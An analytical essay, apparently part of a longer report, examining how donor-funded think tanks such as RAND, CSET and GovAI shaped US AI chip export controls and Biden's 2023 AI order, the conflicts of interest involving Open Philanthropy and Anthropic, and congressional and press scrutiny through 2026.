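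Khan listed control of cloud access among his options in 2021, but nothing connects his paper to this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that issued it, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders were preparing to attach three bills to the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make exporters track where their chips go. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines and give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules. This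 bill comes closest to what Khan and Flynn proposed in 2020, although they had hoped to persuade the allies rather than give them a deadline.

Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the AI Overwatch Act, had tried a milder measure in 2025. His GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) reports that Sacks urged senators to drop it, and Congress left it out of that year's defense bill. A Horizon fellow worked in Banks's office around this time, but the office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Two other Horizon fellows worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce office that enforces them.

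By December 2026 Banks had support from both parties. Elizabeth Warren, a liberal Democrat, backed all three bills, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported the first endorsement from Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told Scott's committee the same day that he believed smuggling was taking place. Huang had once said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips.

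### How the chip controls compare with the 2023 order

The evidence for think-tank influence is more direct for the chip controls than for the order. Named officials have explained how they turned their own published arguments into policy, while RAND has confirmed only that it gave initial recommendations for parts of the order. Alstott and Matheny advised the White House from RAND, but Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan worked on the controls from inside the government, where Sullivan could overrule them. In this they resembled McNamara's recruits, though they lacked their power over budgets.

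The chip controls have also lasted longer. They are still in force after four years, whereas Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Biden adopted both policies without a new law, so Trump could have ended either one. But Trump's first administration had invented the method behind the controls, and members of both parties wanted to stay ahead of China. The order's reporting rules had no comparable support among Republicans by 2025, even though Josh Hawley had proposed stricter ones. If Congress passes the three bills, part of the chip policy will become law, and a later president will not be able to revoke that part by order.

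## Conflicts of interest, safeguards and congressional scrutiny

Three of the people who designed the chip controls had come from CSET, which was funded largely from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. No public evidence shows that Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy asked for the controls, but most critics don't accuse these donors of giving orders. They make several separate complaints, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

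### Whether donors set the agenda

In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said that "strict guidelines" keep funders from influencing RAND's analysis and that Open Philanthropy's gifts had no bearing on its recommendations. A CSET spokeswoman likewise said the center had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations.

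Brendan Bordelon, who reported that investigation, accepted that donors might not dictate findings but still saw a problem with the funding. He told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy often sets few conditions beyond the area it wants a think tank to study. But it gives so much money that think tanks find it hard to refuse, he said, and those that accept all end up telling officials that catastrophic risk is the main problem. People who doubt this become reluctant to say so on the record. Researchers who expect AI to develop in fits and starts, like other technologies, had attracted little money or attention.

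A donor can shape the advice officials hear without changing any analyst's mind. Suppose ten analysts work on AI, and five of them think catastrophe is the main danger. If a donor pays those five to study AI full-time while the other five must fit it in among other subjects, officials will hear mostly from the analysts worried about catastrophe. Every study may be honest, and a rule against interfering with findings would not prevent this imbalance, because it results from the donor's choice of whom and what to fund.

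Open Philanthropy claims some influence. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in 2024 that without its AI grantees, fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help after ChatGPT appeared, and policymakers would have acted more slowly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, which quotes him, reports that the organization has spent more than $580 million on AI safety. Berger claimed credit for speed and expertise rather than for the content of any rule, but a donor also affects policymakers' agenda by getting them to act sooner.

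Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, told Politico that many of the group's AI grantees don't particularly share its concern about catastrophe. The records of CSET and RAND partly support him. Murdick played down superintelligence in front of senators, and RAND tested whether chatbots would help with biological attacks and found no significant effect. These cases are good evidence that the donor did not buy conclusions. They don't answer Bordelon's criticism, because even a reassuring study of biological attacks takes up time that its researchers could have spent on other problems, such as biased hiring software.

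Some RAND staff had similar worries. According to Schreckinger, they feared that RAND had become a vehicle for inserting effective altruism's ideas into policy after taking Open Philanthropy's money. These employees knew RAND better than its outside critics, but those in other fields may also have resented a program that suddenly had more money than theirs. It is unclear how many colleagues agreed with them.

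### Ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, described the Horizon fellowship as the AI industry inserting its own staff into Congress. He thinks fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has specific policy interests. Applied strictly, his rule would also restrict many older fellowships, such as those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which wants Congress to spend more on science. Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon replied that the program pursues no policy goals and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. Levine denied that money motivates Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees.

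Stretton's charge assumes that Open Philanthropy stands in for AI companies. Open Philanthropy did have close links to them. In 2016 Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million for safety work and received no shares in return. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once roomed with its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

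Luke Muehlhauser's case bears more directly on RAND because he recommended Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI gifts to RAND and was one of Anthropic's four directors that year. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. But directors have legal duties to a company whether or not they own shares in it, so Muehlhauser had obligations to an AI developer while helping to choose which AI-policy researchers to fund.

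Matheny's tie to Anthropic was shorter. In September 2023 the company named him one of the first five members of a new trust, which it described in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors at first and a majority within four years. Its members have no financial stake, so they can weigh the public's interest against the stockholders'. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search.

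It is uncertain how much power this gave Matheny. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust without its members' consent, and that Anthropic had not published the size of the majority required. In 2024, after Matheny had left, the company first announced a director chosen by the Trust.

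Hiday said RAND had reviewed the seat for possible conflicts, and he called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee." That addresses financial conflicts, but Matheny also had a duty to help one company fulfill its mission while he advised the government on rules for that company and its competitors. He gave up the seat in December 2023 to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Stein-Perlman. RAND had been proposing AI rules to Congress since March, so its reviewers could have foreseen this potential conflict when they approved the position in September.

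| Tie | Ended | In place when Biden signed the 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna's own stake in Anthropic | Early 2025 | Yes |
| Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board | May 2024 | Yes |
| Matheny's seat on Anthropic's Trust | December 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI board seat of Tasha McCauley, a part-time RAND scientist | November 2023 | Yes |

All four have ended, but only after RAND had advised on the order. Anthropic later announced that Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, had joined the Trust, and a 2026 comment on Stein-Perlman's post lists him among its three remaining members. CNAS publishes on frontier models and chip exports, so Matheny's reason for leaving seems to apply to Fontaine too. The conflict is milder because CNAS takes no institutional positions, but its chief executive still has a say in what its researchers work on.

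Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Outsiders had to take his word for it until early 2025, when he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit so that they could not profit from it personally. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article about the transfer. Levine would not tell the Times which nonprofit it was, but the Washington Examiner describes it as Moskovitz's charity and puts the stake at roughly $500 million. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic was due to go public, the Times valued the stake in the billions. Moskovitz used the occasion to say that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, a position unlikely to raise the share price.

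He no longer has a personal interest, but AI-policy groups may soon have one. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to be a main channel for gifts from people who got rich at Anthropic. TNW, a technology news site, cites an estimate that the fortunes of Anthropic's founders and staff, together with OpenAI's foundation, could produce $37 billion in gifts a year. By comparison, Coefficient has directed about $7 billion in its whole history. TNW's writer concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is starting to depend on the valuations of the companies being scrutinized. A think tank with such donors would lose income if it persuaded the government to adopt a rule that hurt Anthropic's share price.

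RAND is still far from that position, since most of its money comes from federal agencies. The alleged financial motive also explains existing policy rather poorly. The Examiner points out that Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls that Buchanan had helped to design. But CSET's analysts were calling for controls on chipmaking machines in 2020, before Anthropic existed, so nobody can have invented the policy for the company's sake, though the company may benefit from it.

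### Present harms and the largest firms

Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, told Politico that the network's fixation on speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature" of reality. She feared that legislators would neglect harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called talk of cataclysm "speculative science fiction." He wanted to know what the claims were based on and how likely the events were.

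Hiday replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. RAND, with about 2,000 employees, has enough staff to study both. But Venkatasubramanian's concern was Congress, which he believes deals with a technology once and then stops paying attention. If he is right, RAND can study both kinds of harm and still help push one of them off Congress's agenda.

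There is little sign that this happened. Biden's order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers, and Bruce Reed, who led the work on it, worried most about faked voices and images. In 2025 Congress passed a law against sexual images published without the subject's consent, including those made with AI, but no comparable law on catastrophic risk. Congress may have done less about bias or copyright than it would have without the donors, but corporate lobbying against such rules is a simpler explanation.

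Some critics go further and suspect that AI companies encourage talk of extinction to distract officials from rules on privacy and copyright that would cost them money now. Bordelon thought this might be partly true, but said that even critics believed most of the people involved were sincere.

Venkatasubramanian also shares Raji's fear that licenses would entrench the leading firms. Levine disagrees because small companies would be exempt. Each side has a different small company in mind. Suppose a firm needs a license for any training run that costs more than $100 million, and the license costs $20 million in testing and legal work. A leader that spends $1 billion on a run pays 2 percent extra, and a start-up that spends $10 million is exempt, as Levine says. But a challenger that spends just over $100 million pays almost 20 percent extra, and it is the company most likely to take business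 from the leaders.

The charge is therefore fair against licensing, which Alstott proposed in private, and much weaker against the order, which only required reports.

### The House Science Committee's letter

On December 14, 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute under Biden's order, and the members had heard that it planned to pay outside groups for research. According to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a summary from Representative Valerie Foushee's office, they complained that findings in the field were often "self-referential" and had not benefited from expert criticism. They wanted NIST to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other federally funded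 researchers.

The members did not name RAND in the text. But a footnote cites RAND's study of chatbots and biological attacks as a worrying example of research without academic peer review, according to a news report from that month, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. RAND did not publish the final study until January 2024, so the members must have had the preliminary version released in October.

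The same report explains why they were annoyed. On November 2, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told committee staff that the agency intended to make grants to two groups, apparently without any competition. NIST staff then left the plan out of a public session on November 17 and a briefing for congressional staff on December 11. Two people who knew of the plan, one of them at a large technology company, said RAND was one of the groups. RAND did not answer questions about it. After the letter, a NIST spokesperson said the agency was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

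This was the most effective scrutiny RAND's AI work has had. The members asked questions about procedure and method that they could reasonably expect to have answered, and they intervened before NIST had awarded any money. Their example was less well chosen, because Mouton and colleagues had used a comparison group, which many of the alarming claims about chatbots lacked. RAND has its reports reviewed before publication, though it picks the reviewers itself. Academic review would have been more independent but slower.

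Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher, saw the letter as a sign that Congress was noticing ideological views "wrapped up in scientific language." She co-founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so she too had a stake in which kinds of measurement the government funded.

### Cruz's three inquiries in 2024

In his first inquiry, announced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, Senator Cruz asked four agencies to provide records by July 15 of AI staff they had borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He reasoned that outsiders had probably helped, because the agencies had finished more than 100 tasks under Biden's order with only 150 new AI employees. This was a guess, but he had found a real gap in oversight, because agencies don't have to report these assignments to the federal personnel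 office, and nobody outside can easily count them.

Cruz also claimed that "large AI technology companies" were steering policy from the inside, but his main examples were two rich men, Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. Schmidt had reportedly paid for associates to work in the White House science office. Venkatasubramanian, who had also compared the two networks, co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the same office published. Nobody has suggested that Schmidt paid him, but private money reached both sides of the argument over present and future harms.

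In a Senate Commerce Committee letter dated September 13, 2024, Cruz addressed Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Trust, which Matheny had left nine months earlier. Cruz's staff had relied on Anthropic's announcement from September 2023. The company had posted a notice of Matheny's departure by the end of May 2024, although Stein-Perlman noticed that a press article that month listed him among the first trustees without mentioning his departure. The mistake does little to weaken Cruz's argument, because Cruz was asking about Biden's order, and Matheny was a trustee when Biden signed it on October 30, 2023.

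Cruz made a more serious error when he called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who owned part of Anthropic, and it had given money to OpenAI, not received money from it. A reader who took this literally would think AI companies had paid for RAND's research.

Much of the letter is about censorship. Cruz cited contracts from 2021 and 2022 under which the Department of Homeland Security paid RAND for research on misinformation, and he accused RAND of helping the administration silence Americans. He gave no example of RAND getting anything removed from the internet.

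Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in the order, name everyone who had worked on it, and identify staff who had been paid by another organization since January 2021. These requests were better than his accusations, because the answers would settle much of what is still uncertain about the order. RAND had two weeks to respond and does not appear to have published a reply. Cruz's party was then in the minority, so he could not compel RAND to answer. He became chairman in January 2025, but Trump revoked the order the same month, which left Cruz with less reason to pursue the matter.

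Cruz's last target was GovAI. On November 21, 2024, he asked the Justice Department whether GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to disclose it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, he noted that GovAI had its leadership in Britain, lobbied officials in Washington and was about to hold a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. He did not mention that GovAI's main funder was American. GovAI told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate if required. The Justice Department did not immediately comment, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*.

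He also complained that GovAI counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI, which he took as a sign of left-wing politics. Raji, by contrast, complained that the network around Open Philanthropy ignored such problems. Raji describes most of these groups' work more accurately, since GovAI and RAND's AI centers concentrate on the most capable models.

### Press inquiries in 2026 and the critics' own backers

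Newspapers took up the subject again after Anthropic became one of the most valuable companies in the world. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published the records of Matheny's hiring of Buchanan and asked RAND for his comment. Its reporter wrote that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a tie to a donor does not show that the donor dictated anyone's opinions, though it does give a rich person's preferences more weight in the debate. The paper was less cautious in September, when it made the accusation in the headline of Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Eight days later Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, made a similar accusation against a United Nations panel.

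By then the Trump administration had turned effective altruism into a political target. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Pentagon message that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism," and reports that Emil Michael, the department's head of research, called the ideology "dangerous." Critics told Fortune that the administration wanted to discredit public worry about AI before it led to new laws. The Pentagon is among RAND's largest clients, so RAND's leaders have a financial reason to keep some distance from the movement. They also have a financial reason to stay on good terms with its donors.

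The donors' critics have backers too. Bordelon told Schreckinger that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, was among those who feared that effective altruists were slowing the technology down. The firm would gain from lighter rules, just as Anthropic might gain from licenses. Politico belongs to the German publisher Axel Springer, which agreed to license its journalism to OpenAI in December 2023, two days before Bordelon's article on RAND and the order appeared. The Examiner belongs to Philip Anschutz, a billionaire who gives to conservative causes. These ties don't make the reporting wrong, and much of it rests on documents. But a reader who discounts RAND's work because of Open Philanthropy's funding should be equally skeptical of an investor who says that regulation is unnecessary.

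### The Air Force, the surrender study and the Pentagon Papers

By today's standards, early RAND had a major conflict of interest. The Air Force paid for nearly all of its work and stood to gain bombers and missiles from some of its conclusions. RAND had some protections, since it had separated from the manufacturer Douglas Aircraft and was governed by its own trustees. The Air Force contract was broad enough for staff to choose many of their own questions, and colleagues attacked one another's drafts in sessions they called murder boards.

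These protections worked when Wohlstetter's team told the Air Force that its plan for overseas bases was dangerous, but they worked badly in Vietnam. In the mid-1960s Leon Gouré ran RAND's interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors and reported that bombing was wearing down the enemy's morale. Officials who favored the bombing welcomed his briefings. Other RAND researchers read the interviews differently and thought he was telling the client what it wanted to hear, but RAND took years to replace him. No donor-funded institute is yet known to have kept supplying a welcome conclusion about AI that its own staff disputed.

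Congress first turned on RAND in 1958 over *Strategic Surrender*, a study by the RAND sociologist Paul Kecskemeti of how France, Italy, Germany and Japan surrendered in the Second World War. Kecskemeti argued that a losing army can still do a lot of damage, so the winner may do better to offer terms than to demand unconditional surrender. That August, a newspaper article gave the impression that the government was paying for research on how the United States might surrender. After an angry debate, the Senate voted 88 to 2 to forbid the use of federal money for such studies, and the ban became law.

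Kecskemeti had published openly, through a university press, so any senator could have checked the accusation in an afternoon. This did not prevent the outcry, but it let RAND's defenders show that the accusation was false. The Air Force kept its contract with RAND. In his passages on censorship, Cruz, like RAND's critics in 1958, treated research on an unwelcome subject as if it were a plan to bring it about. The members of the House Science Committee behaved much better than the senators of 1958, because they asked whether the research was any good.

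The scandal of 1971 began with a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam that McNamara had ordered. It ran to about 7,000 pages, and RAND held a copy. Daniel Ellsberg, who had contributed to the study, began photocopying it in 1969 with a former colleague, Anthony Russo. He later gave most of it to the New York Times, which began publishing the Pentagon Papers, as the study became known, on June 13, 1971. They showed that successive administrations had misled the public about the war. The Defense Department had the Air Force take charge of the secret documents at RAND, and Henry Rowen, RAND's president and a friend of Ellsberg's, left the job within about a year.

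RAND's safeguards in this period mainly protected the client's secrets, and Ellsberg got past them. No safeguard protected the public's interest in knowing what the analysts knew, and the public learned it through his leak. Similarly, a leaked recording later revealed RAND's work on Biden's executive order on AI.

People outside RAND can see more of its work today. It publishes most of its research on advanced AI and names its donors, and Open Philanthropy has published the sizes and purposes of its gifts. But the strictest rules on conflicts and disclosure apply only to RAND's four federally funded centers, and its AI center, which depends heavily on donors, is not one of them. The AI center relies on RAND's own conflict policies, which are enforced by the same managers who raise the money. Nobody outside RAND and the Biden White House has been able to read what RAND's staff wrote for the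 executive order on AI, whereas the RAND book that a senator denounced in 1958 was on public sale. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." He was talking about Horizon's fellows, but disclosure would help with RAND's private advice as well.
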